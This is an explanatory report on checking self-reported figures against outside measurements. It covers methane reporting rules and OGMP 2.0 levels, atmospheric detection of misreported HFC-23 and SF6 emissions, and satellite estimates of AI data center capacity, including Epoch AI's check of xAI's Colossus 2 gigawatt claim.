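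EPA created a US version of this, the Super Emitter Program, in its 2024 methane rule for oil and gas. In 2025, under the new administration, it postponed the program until January 2027 while it reconsidered the wider rule. The program lets EPA-certified outside groups report any release of at least 100 kg an hour that they detect from a satellite, aircraft or vehicle. EPA reviews the report and passes it to the operator, who must start investigating within five days and report the result within 15. Ignoring the notice breaks the law, unlike ignoring a MARS alert. The threshold is also far below the size of most MARS detections, three-quarters of which exceed 1.5 tonnes an hour.

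The European Union's methane regulation, also from 2024, relies on operators to report their own venting and flaring. Companies in member states must notify the authorities within 48 hours if they vent or flare gas because of an emergency or a fault, or for eight hours or more in a day. A company that doesn't know about a stuck valve, or avoids finding out, will not report it. For large leaks abroad, the regulation has the European Commission set up a rapid reaction mechanism. The Commission can use it to press the governments of exporting countries for information, but can't order a repair.

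## Replacing emission factors with measurements in company reports

An operator can repair a leak after a satellite alert and still leave it out of its yearly emissions report, because reports based on equipment counts and emission factors often don't include faults. After years of studies found such reports too low, regulators and some companies have begun to replace the factors with measurements. Many companies do this through UNEP's voluntary scheme, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0). The European Union passed a law with similar requirements in 2024. The United States also revised its reporting rule that year, but its government now proposes to suspend the rule.

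### Five levels of reporting

Members of OGMP 2.0 report their methane emissions every year, including those from joint ventures that another company operates. A training presentation by OGMP 2.0 (2025) sorts the reports into five levels. The table shows what an invented site that produces 10 tonnes of methane an hour might report at each level.

| Level | What the company does | Result (kg an hour) |
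|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies the output of a whole site or country by one generic factor, here 0.1% | 10 |
| 2 | Makes a separate estimate for each category, such as venting, flaring and leaks | 12 |
| 3 | Applies a generic factor to each type of equipment | 15 |
| 4 | Uses measurements of the equipment and states the uncertainty | 25 ± 5 |
| 5 | Also measures the whole site and reconciles the two totals | 25 ± 5 from the equipment, 45 ± 12 from the whole site |

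Most of the rise between Levels 3 and 4 comes from the site's flare, which receives 400 kg of methane an hour. The generic factor is based on the flare burning 98% of it, which would let 8 kg escape. A crew measuring the exhaust finds that the flare burns only 96%, so 16 kg escapes. Worn compressor seals and gas-driven controllers account for the other 2 kg of the rise.

Woodside, an Australian gas producer, found that three turbines released 70% of the methane at one of its facilities and that changing the guidance on their minimum load could save 700 tonnes a year, according to The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026). Using a single emission factor for every turbine would have hidden the difference between them.

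### When the two totals disagree

A crew that measures equipment piece by piece can miss a source that isn't on its list, and Level 5 is meant to catch such sources. OGMP 2.0's *Reconciliation and Uncertainty (U&R) in methane emissions estimates for OGMP2.0* (2022) defines reconciliation as comparing the Level 4 inventory with independent measurements of the site.

Suppose a contractor flies a drone around the invented site and measures 45 ± 12 kg an hour, compared with 25 ± 5 from the equipment. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is:

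√(5² + 12²) = 13 kg an hour

The gap is 20 kg, so measurement error probably doesn't explain it. The operator can't just file the higher number, because site measurements complement the equipment total rather than replace it, according to Industrial Decarbonization Network's *A guide to OGMP 2.0 Level 4 and Level 5 reporting*. It has to find out why the totals disagree. The drone may have caught a planned release that lasted an hour, the wind reading may have been wrong, or gas may have drifted over from a neighbouring site. Suppose none of these applies, and an infrared camera shows 22 kg an hour escaping from the tank because a dump valve has jammed open. Adding this leak raises the equipment total to 47 kg, which agrees with the drone measurement.

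To turn this reading into a yearly total, the operator needs to know when the valve jammed. Without the fault, the site releases 219 tonnes a year. The fault added 5 tonnes if the valve jammed ten days before the repair, 32 tonnes if it jammed 60 days before, and 193 tonnes if it was open all year. The drone's reading fits all three cases. Tank pressure records or an earlier flight might show when the valve jammed. Otherwise the company has to make a judgement, and a lower figure makes its emissions look better.

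### How much of the world's production is covered

By October 2026, 163 companies representing 43% of world oil and gas production had joined OGMP 2.0, but many were still working towards Level 5, the top reporting level. Production reported at Level 5 had reached 16% of the world total, more than double the share a year earlier, according to ABC Color. EDF, the environmental group behind MethaneSAT, counted 31 operators that reported at least half of their emissions at Level 5, up from seven in 2023.

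UNEP also often says that 33% of production belongs to companies with its "Gold Standard", but that production is not necessarily at Level 5 yet. OGMP 2.0 (2026) awards Gold Standard to companies that are striving for Level 5, and gives them three years to reach it at sites they operate and five at other sites. A company that makes reasonable efforts to get data from its partners can keep the award even if they never provide it.

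Members measure more of their emissions the longer they stay. UNEP's report on 2024, *Invisible but not unseen*, found that companies in their first year of membership had measured 8% of the emissions they reported, and those in their third year had measured 58%. By 2026, more than two-thirds of the methane that members reported was based on detailed measurements.

Participation varies widely by region. Folha de Pernambuco's *Emissões de metano não são medidas corretamente, alerta ONU* puts coverage at 88% of production in Europe, 48% in North America and 16% in Central Asia. Turkmenistan, in Central Asia, has most of the oil and gas sites on UNEP's list of the largest sources.

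### What the company still decides

Measurement corrects outdated or unrepresentative emission factors, and the corrections can be large. Canada's reported fugitive emissions from oil and gas rose by more than 35% when it updated its national inventory method to reflect better data, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2025* (2025).

Dishonesty and convenient choices are harder to correct because the company still arranges the site measurement, even though OGMP 2.0 requires it to be independent of the equipment inventory. In its documentation rules, OGMP 2.0 (2025) asks the company to justify its choice of method and describe the method's limits, including the detection limit. In a planning template, OGMP 2.0 (2026) also asks the company to assess which sources are large enough to matter and describe how it will reconcile the totals and estimate the uncertainty.

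Each of these choices could hide the jammed valve at the invented site. If the drone were less precise, with an uncertainty of ± 30 kg instead of ± 12, the 20 kg gap would fall within the combined error and the totals would appear to agree. They would also agree if the drone flew the day after a maintenance crew freed the valve. Or the company might measure only a few of its sites and, like the team in the first section that sampled 200 valves, find no jammed valve.

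The company largely chooses when to measure. OGMP 2.0's *Use of Site level Technology and Acceptable L4 Methods* (2026), a clarification from July, allows site measurements at any time and doesn't require members to go through the levels in order. An honest company can use an early flight to find equipment that deserves a closer look, but a dishonest one can choose a day when emissions are low.

OGMP 2.0 assesses a company's documentation before accepting that it has reached Level 5, and published guidance on verifying Level 5 reports in November 2026. A reviewer can reject an unsuitable instrument from the paperwork, but is unlikely to learn that someone repaired a valve the day before the measurement flight. UNEP's *A Blueprint for MRV* (2026), which advises governments on methane reporting rules, includes checking reported emissions against empirical evidence.

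The members' total looks suspiciously low, though that doesn't prove they underreported. They reported about 2.5 million tonnes of methane. If companies with 43% of production emitted at the world average, they would account for about 35 million of the IEA's 81 million tonnes, or 14 times what the members reported. Some of the difference must be real. Companies that control their leaks well have more reason to join, and members may own few of the small wells that release so much of the methane in the United States. The two totals may also cover different equipment. But we can't tell from these totals whether members' reports are still several times too low.

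To find out how much underreporting remains when companies take their own measurements, an independent team could fly over members' sites without warning and compare the results with the members' Level 5 reports. A similar aerial campaign checked ordinary company inventories in Colorado.

### The EU's rules and their delay

The EU methane regulation, Regulation 2024/1787, took effect on 4 August 2024 and requires oil and gas producers in the EU to measure their methane emissions. The requirements tighten in steps much like the OGMP levels. Producers' first reports, due in 2025, could use generic emission factors. From 2026 they have to quantify emissions source by source at the sites they operate, and from 2027 also measure whole sites. Independent verifiers check the reports.

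The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so the rules for importers could affect far more methane than the rules for EU producers. *EU Methane Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes duties that were to take effect in stages. Importers have had to report information since May 2025. From January 2027, they also had to show that fuel bought under contracts signed or renewed on or after 4 August 2024 came from producers whose measurement, reporting and verification were equivalent to the EU's. For older contracts, importers need only make "all reasonable efforts".

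Then the Strait of Hormuz closed in February 2026, which disrupted energy markets, and importers warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel. The regulation doesn't ban any imports, but importers risked penalties. In October the European Commission proposed a delay of one year. Member governments supported this while the European Parliament wanted three years, according to UA.News' *EU agrees provisional two-year delay to methane rules for importers*, and on 19 November they settled on two. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* gives the new dates:

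| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Importers show equivalent measurement, reporting and verification | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Importers and EU producers report methane per unit of energy | 5 August 2028 | 5 August 2030 |

The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* reports that the Parliament has since approved the deal by 341 votes to 224, with 31 abstentions. The Council, which represents the governments, still had to endorse it formally. Importers would have until May 2030 to show that their newer contracts comply, so a company that signed a gas contract in September 2024 could buy gas for more than five years before having to prove anything about how the producer measures methane.

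*EU Weighs Delaying Methane Rules as Energy Prices Rise* (McKenna, 2026) reports that climate policy experts and investor groups had warned against weakening the regulation. The Commission must review the regulation by January 2028, including whether enough verifiers exist. The deadline is a year before the import rule starts, so opponents will have another chance to change it.

### The US rule in limbo

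Large US emitters report to EPA under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Subpart W, which covers oil and gas, is the source of the factors for separators and valves in the first section. In 2022 Congress told EPA to base Subpart W on empirical data. In 2024 EPA revised it, updating many factors, letting operators use their own measurements in more cases, and adding a category for releases of at least 100 kg of methane an hour.

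In September 2025, under the new administration, EPA proposed to end reporting for most types of emitter. The proposal would keep some oil and gas companies in the program but suspend their reporting duties until 2034. EPA received more than 50,000 comments and had not made a final decision by early November 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). The existing rules therefore remain in force for more than 8,000 facilities, but EPA has twice postponed the deadline for 2025 data, from March 2026 to October and then to 10 March 2027. Two environmental groups sued over the latest extension.

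National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) notes that companies asked EPA to keep all or part of its greenhouse gas reporting program because they use it to comply with foreign laws and to show that their products have low emissions. But they don't necessarily want stricter measurement. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, describes an oil and gas industry trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal system it relies on.

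States can fill only part of the gap. New York has adopted its own mandatory program. California's rules would survive a repeal because they refer to fixed versions of the federal methods. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities refer to the federal methods without naming a version, so they could become obsolete.

On 29 October 2026 EPA also proposed to abolish the Super Emitter Program, which it had already postponed, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to Biden-Era Oil and Natural Gas* (2026). The proposal would remove storage tank hatches from the components that companies must check in leak surveys, although separate rules for tanks would remain. Tank vents and hatches were by far the most common large sources in the infrared survey described in the first section.

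### Cost and feasibility

EPA estimates that its October proposal would save the industry $45 billion. That figure covers changes to rules on equipment, repairs and reporting, so it is a poor guide to the cost of measurement. The IEA estimates that companies could eliminate around 30% of methane emissions from fossil fuel operations at no net cost. This is a good answer to complaints about the cost of repairs, but a company has to pay for measurements before it knows whether it has any gas to save.

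Importers were worried about supply, but in April 2026 OGMP 2.0 expected sites producing about 1,000 billion cubic metres of gas a year to reach Level 5 by 2030. That is roughly the volume of all gas traded between countries. Much of it will never go to Europe, though, and a forecast for 2030 didn't help an importer that needed compliant gas in January 2027. A delay was therefore reasonable, but the forecast gives little support for extending it again.

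Replacing emission factors with measurements is hardest at small wells. A drone flight costs about the same whether a site produces a lot of gas or almost none, so measurement costs the most per unit of output at the wells where production-based factors are least accurate. Aircraft can reduce the cost by surveying hundreds of sites in a day, including those of companies that would never pay for a flight.

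## When outside measurement can expose a false report

Air measurements exposed the new CFC-11 within a few years and showed that the US methane inventory was far too low, but they wouldn't expose every false report. Those two cases suggest seven conditions to check before trying the same thing in a new field:

1. The activity releases something that the emitter can't hold back. Some CFC-11 escaped whenever a factory blew it into foam.
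2. The background is low or well known. This held for CFC-11 but not for methane.
3. The loss from the air is slow or well known. Doubt about how long CFC-11 lasts left its total emissions uncertain by a factor of about two.
4. The report contains a figure that outsiders can compare with their own, for the same gas, place and period. Yearly totals for the whole United States were too coarse for this.
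5. The instruments cover the right place and time. The CFC-11 stations missed western China, for example.
6. Analysts can separate the source from its neighbours. With CFC-11 they could do this for provinces but not for factories.
7. The measurer doesn't depend on the emitter. A company that hires the drone can choose the day it flies.

The gap between the reported and measured amounts must also be larger than their combined error. If analysts can't separate the sources, they may still be able to show that a national total is wrong. If the measurer depends on the emitter, the measurement may be correct, but outsiders have little reason to trust it.

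A factory can keep its waste gas from showing up in air measurements only by capturing all of it, which also stops the pollution. It may be possible to hide other activities without stopping them, and outside measurement is much weaker in those cases.

### HFC-23 and the claim of near-total destruction

HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas and an unwanted byproduct of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Factories produce one to four tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and can either burn the HFC-23 or release it. China reported that its factories had prevented 45% of their HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017.

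A destruction percentage can't be compared directly with measurements of the air, so *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) converted it to tonnes. China reported making 645,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2017. The paper's figures imply about 24 kg of HFC-23 for each tonne, or 15,500 tonnes in all, and destroying 98% of that would leave about 300 tonnes. Adding the other producing countries brought expected global emissions for 2017 to 2,400 tonnes, which would have been a fall of 87% since 2014.

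Five remote stations showed the opposite. The average mole fraction was 31.1 ppt in 2018 and was rising by 1.1 ppt a year. One ppt of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, and the gas lasts about 228 years, so the mass balance used for CFC-11 gives:

E = 1.1 + 31.1/228 = 1.24 ppt a year, or about 15,300 tonnes

The team's more detailed model gave 15,900 ± 900 tonnes, the highest on record. For 2017, the gap between reported emissions and those estimated from air measurements was 12,500 ± 700 tonnes, far more than measurement error could explain.

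HFC-23 breaks down so slowly in the air that the loss hardly affects the emissions estimate. If its lifetime were really 170 years, the estimate would rise by only about 600 tonnes. Some other industrial gases turn into HFC-23 in the air, but this source is also small. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, estimate it at under 215 tonnes a year.

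There is also good evidence that air measurements can confirm honest reports. Between 1995 and 2014, reported emissions differed from those estimated from air measurements by only 700 ± 1,000 tonnes a year on average, according to the same panel, which advises the Montreal Protocol's members. In 2010 and 2011 factories, mostly in China, destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes a year under a UN scheme that paid for the destruction and verified it, and the air measurements were consistent with those figures.

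The coverage condition failed because the remote stations could measure the world's total HFC-23 emissions but not assign them to countries. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) used data from the Gosan station in South Korea to estimate that eastern China released 5,600 ± 700 tonnes in 2023. China had reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. All the regional estimates together accounted for only 43% of that year's global emissions. India reported zero emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2021 and 2022, and no station is placed to check that.

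### SF6 and a correct total with the wrong sources

Sulfur hexafluoride (SF6) insulates high-voltage electrical equipment. It stays in the air for around 1,000 years, so analysts can ignore its loss, and many stations in Europe measure it. *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, by Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues, used data from 22 of these stations to estimate that Germany released 112 ± 26 tonnes in 2020 and 89 ± 15 in 2023. Germany had reported 88.6 tonnes for 2021, which is within the uncertainty range of both estimates. The German Environment Agency's *Persistent fluorinated greenhouse gases* describes the reported total as plausible.

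But Germany attributed that total to the wrong sources. It put down 68% of its 2022 SF6 emissions to old soundproof windows filled with the gas. Nobody labelled these windows, so the inventory assumes that each one releases its gas on disposal after 25 years. About a third of Germany's SF6 emissions came from one area around Heilbronn in the south-west, roughly 30 tonnes a year, whereas emissions from windows would be spread across the country, with more in the big cities.

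If the national total was about 90 tonnes, the inventory attributed roughly 60 to windows and 30 to everything else. Windows could account for only about 30 tonnes, half of what Germany reported, if the inventory missed Heilbronn's emissions of about 30 tonnes entirely and its other categories were right. The overestimate for windows would then have hidden the industrial source, so a national total that agrees with atmospheric measurements doesn't show that every emitter was reported correctly. Even without the overestimate, comparing totals might have missed the source, because 30 tonnes is barely more than the uncertainty of ±26 tonnes in 2020. A dense measurement network revealed it by showing where the gas came from.

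Suspicion fell on a plant in Bad Wimpfen, near Heilbronn, owned by the Belgian chemical company Solvay, Europe's only manufacturer of SF6. The plant had reported emitting 56 kilograms for 2023, according to GEA's *Umweltministerin verteidigt Vorgehen zu Treibhausgas-Leck* (2026). That is about one five-hundredth of the estimate for the area.

Even with a gap this large, it took years to attribute the emissions to a company. According to Obermaier and Stahl's *Staatsanwaltschaft Stuttgart ermittelt zu Treibhausgas-Leck*, the state's environment ministry learned of the suspicion in June 2023 but still maintained in November 2025 that many users of SF6 in the region could be responsible. After the television programme ZDF frontal and the magazine Der Spiegel reported the case, it conceded that Solvay was the only possible source. The minister told a parliamentary committee that naming the company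 without legally sound proof could have made the state liable for damages, and that it had taken a long time to find an institute able to measure the gas on site. Scientists could identify a likely source with the right map, but the ministry needed evidence that would hold up in court.

*Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations* (2024) estimated that China's SF6 emissions rose from 2,600 tonnes in 2011 to 5,100 in 2021. According to MIT's *Atmospheric observations in China show rise in emissions*, the data came from nine stations in a Chinese network, and the team included the observation centre of China's weather agency. Stations inside the country cover it much better than Gosan can, but outsiders depend on Chinese institutions for the readings. That dependence probably didn't soften this finding much, since it was unflattering to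 China. Remote stations elsewhere also limit how far off a national figure could be, because no country can emit more than the world total.

### Why fossil carbon dioxide is harder

A coal plant without capture equipment releases all the carbon dioxide it produces, and most governments publish detailed emissions figures. But false figures are hard to detect because plants and soils take up and release roughly ten times as much carbon dioxide a year as people emit by burning fuel, and the balance between uptake and release shifts with the weather. If a country left 5% of its fossil emissions out of its report, one unusually dry year could easily hide the omission. Measuring carbon-14 helps somewhat. Fossil fuel is so old that its carbon-14 has decayed, so burning it dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. But laboratories have to analyse the air sample by sample, and nuclear plants also release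 some carbon-14.

Individual large plants are easier to measure, as a rough calculation shows. A 1,000-megawatt coal plant emits about 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, or 250 kg a second. In a wind of 3 metres a second, each metre of the plume's length contains about 83 kg. If the plume is 2 km wide, it adds 42 grams above each square metre of ground. The air there already contains about 6.5 kg, so the increase is 0.6%, which a precise satellite can measure on a clear day. A factory emitting a tenth as much would add only 0.06%, too little to distinguish from measurement noise. Sensors upwind and downwind of a city can also detect its emissions, although its parks and gardens absorb and release carbon dioxide too.

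Outside checks also have less to correct here. Companies weigh and sell fuel, governments tax it, and the carbon in a tonne of a given fuel varies little. A national total is therefore unlikely to be several times too low, as emission factors for leaking valves can be. An outside estimate would have to be accurate to a few percent to improve on it, and plants and soils make that very difficult across a whole country.

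### What a mismatch proves

When several stations agree and the gap between estimated and reported emissions is much larger than the errors in the estimate, the reported total is almost certainly wrong, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

Stanley and colleagues offered two explanations for the HFC-23: factories had destroyed less than China reported, or someone was secretly making HCFC-22 and releasing the by-product. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces one to four tonnes of HFC-23, so an extra 12,500 tonnes of HFC-23 would require about 310,000 to 1.25 million tonnes of secret HCFC-22 production. Reported production worldwide was 947,000 tonnes. Secret plants might explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. An unknown source is also possible, though the Montreal Protocol's technical experts have looked for one and found nothing large enough. Poor destruction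 at known factories therefore seems the most likely cause.

The air measurements still don't establish intent. The reading at Gosan could be the same whether an incinerator keeps breaking down, an operator assumes 98% destruction without measuring it, or an operator switches the incinerator off to save fuel. Montzka and colleagues acknowledge that the air data don't currently show why the emissions continue. To find out, inspectors would need the plants' incinerator logs and fuel bills.

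Small mismatches also occur where there is little reason to suspect fraud. Seven north-western European countries reported 20 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions a year, but their measured emissions were about 150 tonnes. In Australia, measured emissions were lower than reported, at 25 tonnes rather than 55.

The missing 30 tonnes a year at Bad Wimpfen averages 3.4 kg an hour. Air measurements can't show whether staff knew about a release of that size. Stuttgart prosecutors, who can demand records, opened an investigation on an initial suspicion of air pollution and a breach of supervisory duty. In January 2026 the investigation was still against unknown persons.

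### Does being watched change behaviour?

Emissions have sometimes fallen soon after someone exposed them, which is the best evidence that outside scrutiny reduces them. CFC-11 emissions did, but inspections, arrests and demolitions came at about the same time. Emissions of HFC-23 from eastern China fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021, just after Stanley's paper came out, even though world production of HCFC-22, which creates HFC-23 as a by-product, was growing. But the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol also began requiring countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" from 2020, or from when they ratified it. The panel also mentions better-run HCFC-22 production as a possible cause. Emissions then rose again to 5,600 tonnes in 2023.

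Eastern China's HFC-23 emissions rose from 2015 to 2019 even though the nearby Gosan station had been recording the gas since 2008. Factory managers may not have known what the station could detect, or may not have expected anyone to act on its measurements.

A proper test would compare emitters within range of the stations with similar ones outside it, but nobody has direct measurements of the second group. Subtraction gives a crude substitute:

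| | 2019 (tonnes) | 2023 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 8,000 | 5,600 | −30% |
| Rest of the world | 9,300 | 8,500 | −9% |

The watched region improved more, as expected if monitoring has a deterrent effect. However, the uncertainty on the second row is well over 1,000 tonnes. The same pattern would also appear if China had tightened its rules for other reasons or if production had moved to parts of China that Gosan doesn't cover.

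Payment may matter more than monitoring. The UN scheme that verified HFC-23 destruction also paid for it, through credits that rich countries bought. As the payments ended, global emissions grew from 9,600 tonnes in 2009 to 14,500 in 2014. Evidently, some factories that had installed incinerators stopped using them.

Bad Wimpfen is a clearer case of emissions falling under pressure, but the pressure was legal as well as public. Researchers were already measuring about 30 tonnes of SF6 a year around Heilbronn in 2021–2023, without any visible effect. The state later imposed stricter conditions, Solvay sued, and in December 2025 they agreed on a five-month trial period in which the company had to look for leaks or risk a penalty of up to €100,000. Solvay says it has replaced valves, and the minister put the fall in emissions at about four-fifths, according to the Particle.news summary *Solvay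 Faces Criminal Complaint as Regulators Enforce SF6 Orders at Bad Wimpfen*. Spiegelsberger's *Nach Protest gegen Solvay* (2026), written for an environmental group that had protested against the company, reported in September that the leaks were still not fully closed.

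## Estimating a data center's capacity from images

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building before the chips overheat. Like the CFC-11 factories, a data center therefore releases something it can't hold back. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation estimates a site's capacity by counting the cooling units in satellite images and multiplying by the estimated capacity of each. A bottom-up emissions inventory uses the same calculation, but here an outsider counts the equipment.

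### Finding and recognizing a site

The analysts usually start from a news report, a company announcement or a permit, so sites that nobody has mentioned are much harder to find. For example, they learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. They then searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

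A big building with a flat roof could also be a warehouse or a factory. To tell the difference, analysts look for three kinds of equipment:

- Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand beside the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in rows along the walls, without fans.
- In the United States, a substation usually looks like a gray slab covered with transformers and cables. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

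A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, and a substation next to a data center may belong to a neighbour, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a set of case studies from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy group.

Free Sentinel-2 images, which have 10-metre pixels in visible light, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and when roofs were finished. Analysts who want to count fans have to buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which exist only for scattered dates. To fill the gaps, Epoch AI assumes as a rule of thumb that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing.

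### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. It fitted separate models for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils. From the capacity of one unit, Epoch AI calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

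Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and total facility power.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 MW per tower, or 210.5 MW in all. A permit document puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

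144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power is about 175 to 210 MW.

Data centers in the US normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their power. The generators can often carry the whole site at peak load, so their combined power gives a rough estimate of the site's capacity. This estimate is less reliable than it used to be, because the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup power. Plans can also change after a company files them. And a permit application is still a self-report, although a company has less reason to exaggerate to an air quality regulator than to investors.

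For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. The sources' estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. For all eight planned buildings, that range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Around the end of 2025, it gave a slightly wider range, with an 80% chance that the true value was between 66% and 150% of the estimate, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*.

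In principle, a cooling unit could have half or twice the capacity that the model predicts, because capacity depends on operating choices, such as fan speed, that a photograph doesn't show. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so the errors would probably be larger at a new site.

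These errors determine how large a false claim must be for images to expose it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of estimates are within a factor of about 1.7 of the true capacity. A company that claims twice the capacity that images suggest would have trouble attributing the gap to estimation error, but images alone could not expose an exaggeration of 20% or 30%.

The bell curve leaves out mistakes in identifying the equipment, which can be far larger. Epoch AI's cooling tower model estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, but the analysts later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. Cooling towers can remove far more heat than dry coolers with similar fans, because evaporating water carries away much more heat than blowing dry air. The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that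 size, but an error that doubled a smaller figure might have looked plausible.

The model can't estimate a building's capacity from its cooling equipment if none is visible. Such a building isn't necessarily small. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

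### From megawatts to chips

Companies often state their capacity in chips, so an estimate in megawatts needs one more step:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The other parts of the servers and the rest of the IT equipment use power in addition to the chips. To account for both, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 for servers not made by Nvidia. If each chip uses 1,000 watts, a site with 100 MW of IT power can run about 57,000 chips in such servers.

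Images can't show which chips a data center contains, although pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of racks are planned. Heim and Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number and type of chips are so hard to determine from them. Epoch AI infers the chip type from its estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale.

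A wrong guess about the chip can matter more than an error in the power estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Chinese site with Huawei chips at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips, works out to about 1,180 per megawatt. Epoch also had to rely on reports for a Horinger building still under construction. It multiplied the reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding area.

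### The gigawatt that Musk announced

xAI acquired a warehouse in Memphis, Tennessee, for Colossus 2 in March 2025. In an image from 22 August, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers. They estimated roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and arrived at the same 200 MW.

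In November, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the site would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026, which matched xAI's projection of 12 months from the start of construction. Estimates for future dates depend heavily on company plans, because images can't show what hasn't been built yet.

On 17 January 2026, Musk posted on X that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 GW in April. On 19 January, Epoch AI replied that the site probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. Its cooling could handle about 350 MW, which wasn't enough to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, when cold air helps the equipment shed heat.

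The dates come from the posts themselves, which ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reproduces. That article's own text dates Musk's announcement to Monday, 19 January, as does 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). Both seem to give the date of the reply instead. Komersant.ua's *Musk's company is the first in the world* was already reporting the announcement on 18 January.

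Figures the company published later allow a rough check of Epoch AI's reply. By those figures, 110,000 GB200 chips use 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts each, and about 2.2 kilowatts each with the other IT equipment. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need 1.2 GW of IT power, and 350 MW of cooling could support at most about 160,000 chips.

For Musk's figure to be right, the cooling estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2.9, well beyond the twofold error that product specifications allow. His post could be read as also counting xAI's older Memphis site, Colossus 1, but the total would still fall short of his figure. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW of IT power and now lists Colossus 2 at 239 MW for January. With cooling and other overheads at a peak PUE of 1.4, the two together would have drawn about 0.8 GW. More likely he was describing the site as planned, or counting chips that xAI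 couldn't yet run.

### What the stock market filing added

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and then filed to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes the filing, which describes a first cluster at the site with about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power", and a second with 110,000 newer GB300 processors and 220 MW. The next phase would add at least 220,000 processors and over 400 MW.

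The first of these figures is good evidence that the method works. Ontiveros and colleagues had counted chillers to estimate about 200 MW and 110,000 chips. Their estimate was nearly right, and they published it in September 2025, months before the filing, when the company hadn't released a figure of its own.

Epoch AI's current timeline is weaker evidence, because it uses the filing's numbers. The organisation takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers and multiplies it by its usual 1.14 to get IT power:

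| Date of image | Server power in the filing (MW) | Epoch AI's IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 210 | 239 |
| 6 April 2026 | 210 + 220 = 430 | 490 |
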